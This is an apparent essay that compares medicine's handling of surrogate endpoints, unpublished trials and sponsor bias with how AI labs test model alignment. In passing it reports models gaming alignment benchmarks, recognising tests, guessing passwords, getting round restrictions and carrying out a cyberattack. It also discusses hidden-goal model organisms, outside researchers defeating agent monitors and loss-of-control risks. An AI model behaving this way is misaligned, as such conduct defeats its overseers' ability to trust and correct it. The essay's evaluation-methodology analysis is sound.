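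Because the FDA requires follow-up, we can check how often these surrogates were right. Three groups of researchers have done so for cancer drugs. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) includes results from Liu, Cliff and Kesselheim, who looked at approvals with at least five years of follow-up. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covered a slightly longer period. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) looked only at drugs that later received full approval.

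| Source | Approvals covered | Benefit counted | Share that showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACR | 46, from 2013–2017 | Longer or better life | 43% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012–2020 | Longer life | 30% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 102 with full approval, from 1992–2022 | Longer life | 33% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 35 of those, with quality-of-life results | Better life | 40% |

Some of the other drugs had no results yet. They made up 15% of the approvals in Liu's study, *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), and 37% in Naci's. In each study, about half of the drugs with results showed a benefit.

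The true share is probably somewhat higher. In many cancer trials, patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which narrows the difference in survival. Other trials are too small to detect a modest gain. But some drugs that improved a surrogate did shorten lives, most often when the improvement was small or the drug was very toxic, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

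Relying on surrogates also got some excellent drugs to patients early. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, and 68% of the gain came from three approvals. A regulator might reasonably accept many useless drugs in exchange for a few like these, provided it can later identify and withdraw the useless ones.

For a long time the FDA was slow to do this. It approved the lymphoma drug pralatrexate in 2009, and the confirmatory trial is now due to finish in 2030. In 2022, government inspectors found that for 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, the trials had missed their original completion dates. That year Congress passed a law that lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The law also sped up withdrawals and made companies report progress every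 180 days.

The FDA withdrew 6 cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since. In one analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. The law doesn't explain all of this change, because the FDA had already begun to review old approvals. But starting the confirmatory trial early does seem to help. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose trials were under way at approval took a median of 2.8 years to get full approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it.

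The confirmatory trial can itself use a surrogate, which leaves a large gap in the duty to confirm. In Liu's study, 63% of the 46 approvals became full approvals, although only 43% of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. Of the study's 48 conversions to full approval over a longer period, 60% relied on surrogates.

### What alignment scores stand in for

AI labs want a model to behave as intended in real use, including when the stakes are high and nobody is checking. They can't measure that directly before release, so they report scores that should correlate with it.

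| Score | Outcome it stands in for | How the score could improve without the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | People don't get serious help with causing harm | The model learns to spot the typical wording of test requests |
| Honesty benchmark | The model tells users the truth, even about its own mistakes | The model learns more facts |
| Audit score | The model behaves well in real situations | The model learns what the grader likes |
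| Low rate of a named misbehaviour, such as guessing passwords | The model respects limits in general | The model stops guessing passwords but gets round other restrictions |

Sometimes the score is close to the outcome itself. A lab that only wants its model to guess fewer passwords can test that directly under realistic conditions. If the lab also concludes that the model is trustworthy, it is using the score as a surrogate for trustworthiness.

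A model can give more true answers because it knows more, without being any less willing to deceive. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses that found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". This would be a little like crediting a drug for good results in patients who were healthier to begin with.

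### Training on the measure

A test score can be a good guide to a model's real behavior until a lab starts training on it. Suppose a lab tests whether coding models report that a program they wrote doesn't work. Models that report it in 80% of test cases also do so in about 80% of real ones, so the test is accurate. The lab then trains a model on thousands of similar cases and rewards it for reporting the failure.

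The model could earn the full reward by learning to admit failures in general, or by learning to admit them only in short, tidy exercises. If it mostly learns the narrower habit, its test score might rise to 99% while its honesty in real work rises only to 82%. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

New test prompts would correct for a lucky score, but if they resemble the training cases, the model would score 99% on them too. The same thing can happen without the lab training on the test itself, if the training tasks look like the test or if the AI model that grades the test also assigns rewards during training.

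Anthropic may face this problem with the password-guessing described earlier. If the training environments it added to discourage cheating include login screens, a later fall in password-guessing on a login-screen test will be hard to interpret. A test of a restriction that the training didn't cover would be more informative.

The closest parallel in medicine is probably a group of drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Patients have plaques of a protein called amyloid in their brains, so companies designed antibodies to clear the plaques. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, eight such antibodies reached Phase III trials and had a strong effect on plaque, the surrogate measure, but only two showed any sign of slowing mental decline.

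The problem could be worse for AI in one respect, because training may teach a model to recognise a test, while an antibody can't learn to recognise a brain scan. But a lab can write a new alignment test in days and keep it away from the people who train the model, whereas medical researchers need years to find and validate a new surrogate.

In 2026, critics questioned whether labs had taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them more aligned. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is "hard to tell" whether training simply taught models to game the benchmarks companies report, linking to a post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. She wrote this in September, after a series of misalignment incidents had led OpenAI and Anthropic to slow some of their training.

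The labs still present better scores as evidence of better alignment, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5. They also have some evidence from outside benchmarks, such as GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks. This evidence makes it less likely that the whole improvement is an artefact of benchmarks, though it would be weaker if Astra's training had included similar tasks.

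Cotra's modest claim seems right on the published evidence. Outsiders can't judge whether a score still means anything without knowing how closely the lab's training resembled the test, and system cards give only scattered details about that. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their underlying evidence, so that other scientists don't have to rely on their judgement.

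### A written test and a laboratory

Researchers have compared a surrogate measure with something closer to the real outcome in at least one important AI case. The question was whether AI can help an untrained person do laboratory work that might contribute to a biological weapon, which concerns capability rather than alignment.

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on written questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. Many people took scores like this as a sign that novices with AI could soon do dangerous work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to a group with AI models or a group with only the internet. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted basic laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence.

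The AI group did not do significantly better at completing the three core tasks together, though AI seemed to help with individual steps. A member of the trial team wrote in a post for METR that the result surprised most of the biologists and forecasters who had made predictions.

The written test measured how well the model answered questions, but the trial also depended on how well novices could use those answers. They had to ask good questions, follow the answers and work with their hands. About 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, which the models could have used to work out what had gone wrong. People with more practice at using AI might have gained more.

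The trial was also fairly small. If 5% of novices could complete the tasks without AI, a trial of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant effect run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Without one, people can easily repeat "no significant gain" as "no gain". The result applies only to models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

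In this case the surrogate probably made AI look more dangerous than it was. With an alignment score, the more worrying error would be to make a model look safer than it is. The trial can't show how often alignment scores mislead, but it is a good example of how to check one. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading written test of biology. Time was the greater obstacle, because the study took four people more than a year, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

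### What validating an alignment measure would take

To validate an alignment score, researchers would have to do for training techniques what the 123 blood pressure trials did for drugs. For each technique, a lab would train one version of a model with it and one without, then record how much the technique changed the score and, later, how much it changed behaviour in real use. With enough techniques, the lab could see whether those that improve the score more also improve behaviour more, and how much the score has to improve before users are likely to notice better behaviour.

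Even if models with higher scores behave better, raising the score may have no effect on behaviour, because a careful developer may produce models that both score well and behave well. Such a correlation would be like the individual-level correlation in medicine.

The lab would also have to keep the test out of training and write down its predictions before seeing the real results. It would have to repeat the exercise when it adopted a new kind of technique, for the same reason that trials of blood pressure pills can't show whether kidney surgery works. A score that predicts real results for techniques that add training examples might not do so for one that edits a model's activations.

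Vaccaro and colleagues propose using safe tasks to estimate dangerous capabilities, which nobody can ethically test in full. Researchers would first show that a safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks, and only then use it to draw conclusions about the dangerous one. The paper suggests, as an example of a sufficient threshold, that the predictions explain more than 25% of the variation in new data. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which would count as low in the review of cancer surrogates. Researchers would still not have tested whether the safe task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

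Severe alignment failures raise a similar difficulty. The CAST investigators could stop two drugs after 78 deaths among 1,455 patients because heart attack survivors die fairly often. If only one in a million patients on placebo had died, the investigators would have needed about 12 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that made deaths 2.5 times as common.

Popular AI models are used enough to produce numbers like that, but someone would still have to recognise each failure, and a model that sabotaged its developer's work might leave little trace. For the worst outcomes, such as a model permanently escaping human control, nobody can wait for enough cases to calculate a correlation.

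Labs can partly validate an alignment score with model organisms. Researchers give some models a hidden goal and leave others alone, so they know which models have the goal and can check whether the score separates the two groups. This validates the score only for planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

Labs can also count minor incidents, such as a model getting round a small restriction, and assume that severe ones rise and fall with them. But minor incidents are another surrogate, and counting nonlethal events would have failed as a measure of deaths in CAST. Patients on the drugs had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonlethal events to those on placebo, but more than twice as many of them died.

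## Results that are never published

Doctors mostly judge a drug by its published results. If researchers and journals publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones, readers will overestimate the drug, even if every published trial was large and measured the right outcome. This tendency, called publication bias, is hard to measure because unpublished results are hard to find, but researchers were able to count them for antidepressants.

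### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

A company that wants approval for a drug has to give the FDA the results of all its Phase II and III trials, and the agency sees the plans before the trials start. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) therefore used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants as a complete list of trials and searched medical journals for each one.

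| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The drugs beat placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data, but by 0.41 in the published results. The study couldn't determine whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

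Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count. Journal articles overstated the average effect by 0.05 for the newer drugs and 0.10 for the older ones. This is a clear improvement, but the sample is small, and the eight negative trials not reported as negative all concerned just two of the drugs.

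### How an unfavourable result disappears

The simplest way to keep a failed result out of view is to leave the whole study unpublished. Five of the seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone failed, and none of those five appeared in a journal. A doctor who looked the drug up in the journals would have found only the two positive trials.

Researchers can also publish a trial but switch its main outcome to a measure that happened to show a benefit. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure. If a trial has 12 independent measures, the chance that at least one of them looks significantly beneficial is 1 − 0.975^12, or 26%.

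Even when the outcome measure is fixed, researchers can choose the analysis after seeing the data. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine each failed. A journal article then pooled them, used a different method for handling dropouts than the main planned analysis, and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the planned method, the effect was 0.10 and not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28). The article did include the two negative results, but not until the fifth page of its results section, and its abstract omitted them.

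### Registration and whether it helped

Medicine's remedy is registration, in which investigators enter a trial's design and main outcome in a public database before the trial starts. Anyone can then see whether they reported the results and whether the reported outcome is the planned one. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 a committee of leading medical journals made advance registration a condition of publication. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required investigators to post results, generally within one year of a trial's end.

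The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), a study of 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

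Unpublished trials can't explain the fall in the success rate, because investigators publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the rate fell because registration stopped investigators from switching outcomes. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If investigators had been free to report those measures as the main outcome, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

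Other explanations are possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, about the same as before. Industry involvement doesn't fit as an explanation either, because it was very common in the later trials and should have favoured positive results.

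A move away from surrogate endpoints might also have contributed. Going by the main outcomes the paper lists, about half of the earlier trials used a surrogate, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the later ones. But the fall is just as steep among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, where the number showing a benefit went from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

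The dates are a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so most of these probably registered partway through. Registering then would still have stopped the investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than registering at the start. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

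A fairer test compares registered and unregistered trials from the same period. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) did this with trials from Cochrane reviews. Trials not registered in advance had odds ratios 19% more favourable to the treatment, but the confidence interval ran from 35% more favourable to 2% less. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, 89% of unregistered trials had favourable results, compared with 64% of registered ones, but only 35 trials were unregistered. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, found almost no difference (56% and 53%).

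Researchers who register their trials may also run them better in other ways, which would make registration look more effective than it is. Registration probably reduces overstatement, but by much less than the drop from 57% to 8% suggests.

### Rules that people don't follow

The effect may be modest partly because investigators often ignore their registered plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles on the subject and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Some researchers may have disclosed the change, which would make it much less worrying.

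In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to declare changed outcomes. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke that standard, and the trials included 365 new outcomes in total that weren't declared as new. The team wrote to the journals about all 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two rejected every letter they received.

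Many investigators also don't post their results. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials that the US reporting rule very likely covers had no results in the registry. In March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine them up to $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary warnings and only eight formal notices since 2013. Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies in October.

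European regulators have recently made faster progress. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a study from earlier in the year that found half of Europe's drug trials were breaking a new transparency law. After 20 health groups complained, the agency began to publish the share of trials with overdue results, and by November that share was below 10%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and regulators don't seem to check whether the documents companies upload contain the required results.

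### Alignment research has no list of attempts

Nobody could repeat the antidepressant study for alignment techniques, because no agency or public registry has a list of the techniques labs have tried. Researchers can register a study voluntarily on general platforms such as the Open Science Framework, but Gringras calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) write in *Reproducibility* that AI conferences and journals don't require registration and that AI researchers seldom publish negative results.

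A lab can try a dozen techniques and describe only the one that worked, or run forty evaluations and report only thirty. It may have good reasons for leaving results out, such as a faulty test or a lack of time to write everything up, but outsiders can't check them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safety measures, and that they often described the results too vaguely to be useful.

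Labs do publish some unfavourable results. OpenAI reported that its confirmation policy did little for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported that all its production models tried to obtain credentials in its login test.

These admissions make it less likely that the labs hide everything embarrassing, but they don't show how many similar techniques a lab tried and dropped.

Labs also have a lot of freedom in how they analyse a test. In the scaffolding study, Gringras used an AI model to judge whether responses were refusals. Gringras calculated that searching for keywords instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Someone reading only the final paper might have found either method reasonable.

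Vaccaro (2026) gives a more extreme example in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates that are too close to a number they have just seen. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, with different models, prompts, questions and rules for handling unusual answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as evidence that the result was robust.

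An AI researcher can run another version of an experiment in seconds for a few cents, and the discarded versions do not appear in the paper.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Vaccaro proposes a template for preregistering experiments on AI agents. Before collecting data, researchers would publish the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rules for discarding answers. If another model grades the answers, they would also specify the grader's version and prompt. They would disclose how many prompts and models they had tried in pilot tests. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have chosen it because it gave the expected answer, which would make the registered test less independent than it looks. PREP-eval, a protocol cited in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), covers AI evaluations more generally.

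AI researchers can often run an experiment privately before they register it, so a registered plan doesn't prove they hadn't already seen the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. The plan has to define which future models qualify, so researchers can't wait for a convenient one.

This would suit AI labs quite well, because they release new models every few months. A lab could register a test and a prediction before it trains its next model with the same technique. If the prediction failed, the lab wouldn't know whether the original result was a fluke or the technique had stopped working on the newer model, but either way it would learn not to rely on it.

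Researchers have already preregistered a few alignment and safety studies, including the main scaffolding study. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which tests alignment interventions on groups of interacting models in 16 languages, preregistered three of its four studies on OSF. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) preregistered four of its five experiments and lists where the researchers departed from their plans.

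*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, shows why such a list is useful. The researchers had planned to exclude empty responses, but they instead gave GPT-5.2's empty responses a high score for harmful omission. They disclose that under the original rule, five of the six models met the criterion for their first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 didn't (*p* = 0.08). Readers could not have noticed the change without the registered plan.

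A study can also be called "preregistered" without being publicly registered. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, uses the word to mean that the researchers saved their predictions in a timestamped file in their own project records. This is better than nothing, and the paper discloses it. But if researchers abandon a disappointing study, outsiders won't learn from a private file that the study existed.

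### Discounting a result when the attempts are unknown

Readers who don't know how many attempts came before a published result can still calculate how strong the evidence would be under different assumptions. Suppose 30% of the techniques a lab tries work, and each test passes a working technique 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. The lab runs *k* independent tests on each technique and publishes if any test passes. A working technique then gets published with probability 1 − 0.2^*k*, and a useless one with probability 1 − 0.95^*k*.

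| Attempts per technique | Working techniques published | Useless techniques published | Chance that a published technique works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 79% | 35% |

After 30 attempts, a published result is hardly any evidence that the technique works, since the chance was already 30% before anyone ran a test. If the four rows are equally likely, the average publication rate is 95% for working techniques and 34% for useless ones, so a published technique has a 54% chance of working. In practice, repeated tests of one technique tend to give similar results, so ten attempts weaken the evidence less than ten independent ones would.

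Estimating how many attempts it would take to produce the result by luck can also help. If a useless technique would do this well 4% of the time, 17 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one such result, and a lab could easily have made that many. If a useless technique would do this well only once in 10,000 times, an even chance takes about 6,900 attempts. That many is much less plausible, though Vaccaro's 2,430 versions suggest that an automated search could make them. Readers can therefore discount very strong results less for hidden attempts, but those results may still come from an unrealistic test or a poor surrogate.

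With a good record of past results, readers wouldn't have to guess how much to discount published ones. Of the 48 older antidepressant trials that looked positive in journals, the FDA also judged 37 (77%) to be positive. The average published effect needed to be cut by about a quarter for the older drugs and a sixth for the newer ones.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) suggests a similar measure for whole fields, the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that look successful minus the share that hold up. Chauhan estimates these shares at 92% and 36% for psychology, a gap of 56 percentage points. The figure is rough, and it includes the effects of small samples and flexible analysis as well as unpublished studies. Alignment researchers can't yet calculate their own gap with any confidence because so few of their results have been independently checked.

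### Research that nobody can plan

Some researchers may object that alignment is too young a field for fixed plans. Much of the most useful work is watching models do unexpected things, and a rule that allowed only planned analyses would suppress it.

Registration applies to confirmatory claims, such as "this technique halves deception", and researchers remain free to explore as long as they label the results as exploratory. For example, *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond to persuasion, registered two hypotheses, and neither held up. The paper reported both failures, described an unexpected pattern in the data, and labelled nearly everything else as exploratory. Readers can find the pattern interesting without mistaking it for a successful prediction.

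Labs also have commercial reasons to keep their plans private. They could deposit a sealed plan with an outside body, which would publish it when the model was released, or after a fixed period if the lab dropped the project. The outside body would then have a list of attempts, which alignment research currently lacks.

Anthropic could not have registered its discovery that some of its training environments rewarded password-guessing in advance, but it could register a test of whether repairing those environments solves the problem. Before training the next model, it would write down the login scenarios, the number of runs and how far the rate of guessing has to fall for the repair to count as a success.

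## Developers who test their own products

Registration holds developers to their plans, but developers still write the plans. A drug company chooses what to compare its drug with, at what dose and for how long, and an AI lab makes similar choices when it tests its own model. Medical researchers can measure how much it matters who makes these choices, because they can compare trials that companies pay for with trials that governments and charities pay for.

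### The same drugs with different sponsors

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers on how the results of drug and device studies vary with who funds them. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

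The company-funded studies were about as good as the others at randomising and following up patients, and better at blinding. Checking them against a standard list of design flaws would therefore not have revealed the difference. However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

Companies might get better results because they test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by examining antidepressants and antipsychotics that several trials had compared with each other. Effexor and Prozac, for example, have different manufacturers. If Effexor does better against Prozac when Effexor's manufacturer pays for the trial than when it doesn't, the drugs themselves can't explain the difference.

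On average, a drug looked about 50% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. An earlier version of the paper estimated the gap at 36%, or 0.15 standard deviations. Even 0.15 standard deviations is about half the average advantage that antidepressants showed over placebo in the FDA's files.

Differences in trial design and enrolled patients explained little of the gap. It shrank as registration requirements came in, which suggests that much of it came from companies not publishing unfavourable trials. But Oostrom compared trials of the same sets of drugs, so her estimate leaves out any advantage a company gains by testing its drug against a weak competitor.

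### How a sponsor can shift results without fraud

A company can test its drug against one that is likely to do worse. Johansen and Gøtzsche (1999), in *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents encountered during meta-analysis*, looked at trials of the antifungal drug fluconazole in cancer patients. Some compared it with amphotericin B, an effective older drug. Most patients on amphotericin B took it by mouth, but the body absorbs very little of it that way.

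The dose of the competing drug also matters. Geddes, Freemantle and colleagues (2000) found in *Atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia* that newer antipsychotics did better than older ones largely in trials that used high doses of the older drugs. At moderate doses, the older drugs worked as well as the newer ones and patients tolerated them as well overall, though they still caused more movement problems.

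A company can also choose which months to report. In 2000, a journal article on the painkiller celecoxib gave six months of results from two trials that had run for longer, and the drug seemed easier on the stomach than its competitors. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002) pointed out in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* that the advantage disappeared over the full length of the trials.

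Finally, a developer's wording can make its product look safer than the results suggest. In a large trial of the painkiller Vioxx, 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older drug. The published report described this as a lower rate on naproxen, which made it sound as if naproxen protected the heart. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx four years later, after another trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

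An AI lab has all of these options. It can compare a new model with an older one that did badly, run the model at the reasoning setting where it behaves best, or stop looking for problems once the results seem good enough. A recent example of wording comes from Anthropic, though it concerns capability rather than alignment. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

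Small errors can also favour the developer. METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

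### How medicine limits the sponsor's influence

The FDA can check a company's summary against the underlying data. Companies submit data for each patient, and the agency's statisticians rerun the main analysis and try others. Inspectors also visit some trial sites to compare the submitted data with the original records. The FDA holds companies to the analysis they planned, which helps explain why its verdicts on antidepressant trials were much less favourable than the journal articles. European regulators have traditionally relied more on the companies' own analyses.

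During a trial, many companies use an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. Neither the patients nor the company knows who is getting the drug, but the committee reviews each group's results at set times. This lets it protect patients without giving the company a chance to adjust the trial to suit the results. A committee of this kind ended the torcetrapib trial.

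The committee also follows rules on how strong the evidence must be before it recommends stopping. If a company looked at its data five times and stopped at the first statistically significant difference, a useless treatment would have about a 14% chance of producing one, instead of 5%. Committees therefore usually demand much stronger evidence to stop a trial early for success.

Data monitoring committees aren't completely independent of the company, which usually appoints and pays their members. They can only recommend stopping a trial, but a company that continued against that advice would have to justify its decision to regulators and ethics committees, and perhaps later in court.

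Medicine's third answer is disclosure. Journals ask researchers to declare who funded a study and what financial ties they have, and US law requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented trials that varied in rigour and stated funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as the funder as when it named the US National Institutes of Health. The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as well as weak ones, so disclosure made them more sceptical without helping them tell good evidence from bad.

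### The pressures on AI labs

Each week of further testing delays a lab's revenue from its new model and gives rivals more time to release theirs. The testers are usually employees, and AI labs commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a bad result can cost the testers money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Few of the people who run a lab's internal alignment evaluations would meet that standard.

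Labs do have reasons to want accurate tests, including some that drug companies lack. They use their own models in their research, so a model that misleads its users may mislead them first. A catastrophic loss of control would harm their employees along with everyone else. But Cotra points out that employees stand to gain much more than outsiders from moving fast, so they may accept risks that outsiders wouldn't.

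It is therefore hard to say whether AI labs' results are more or less biased than drug companies'. A comparison like Oostrom's would need tests of the same model by its developer and by people who don't depend on the developer for access, and there are few of these. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were about models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

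### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders have mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging its successor. Some risks depend less on the model than on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A finished model may also recognise the tests. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's systems carried out a cyberattack, and Apollo thinks testing final models could not have caught the underlying problem because it arose much earlier in development.

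Apollo's solution is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Some evidence suggests that this finds things the company has missed. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises from 2026 in which outside researchers tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

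In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. METR staff had already started eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic on 12 August, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

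OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
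| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks, to be followed by a fuller assessment in 2027 |

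The Transluce project will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw chains of thought and transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

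Transluce itself writes that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other researchers say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

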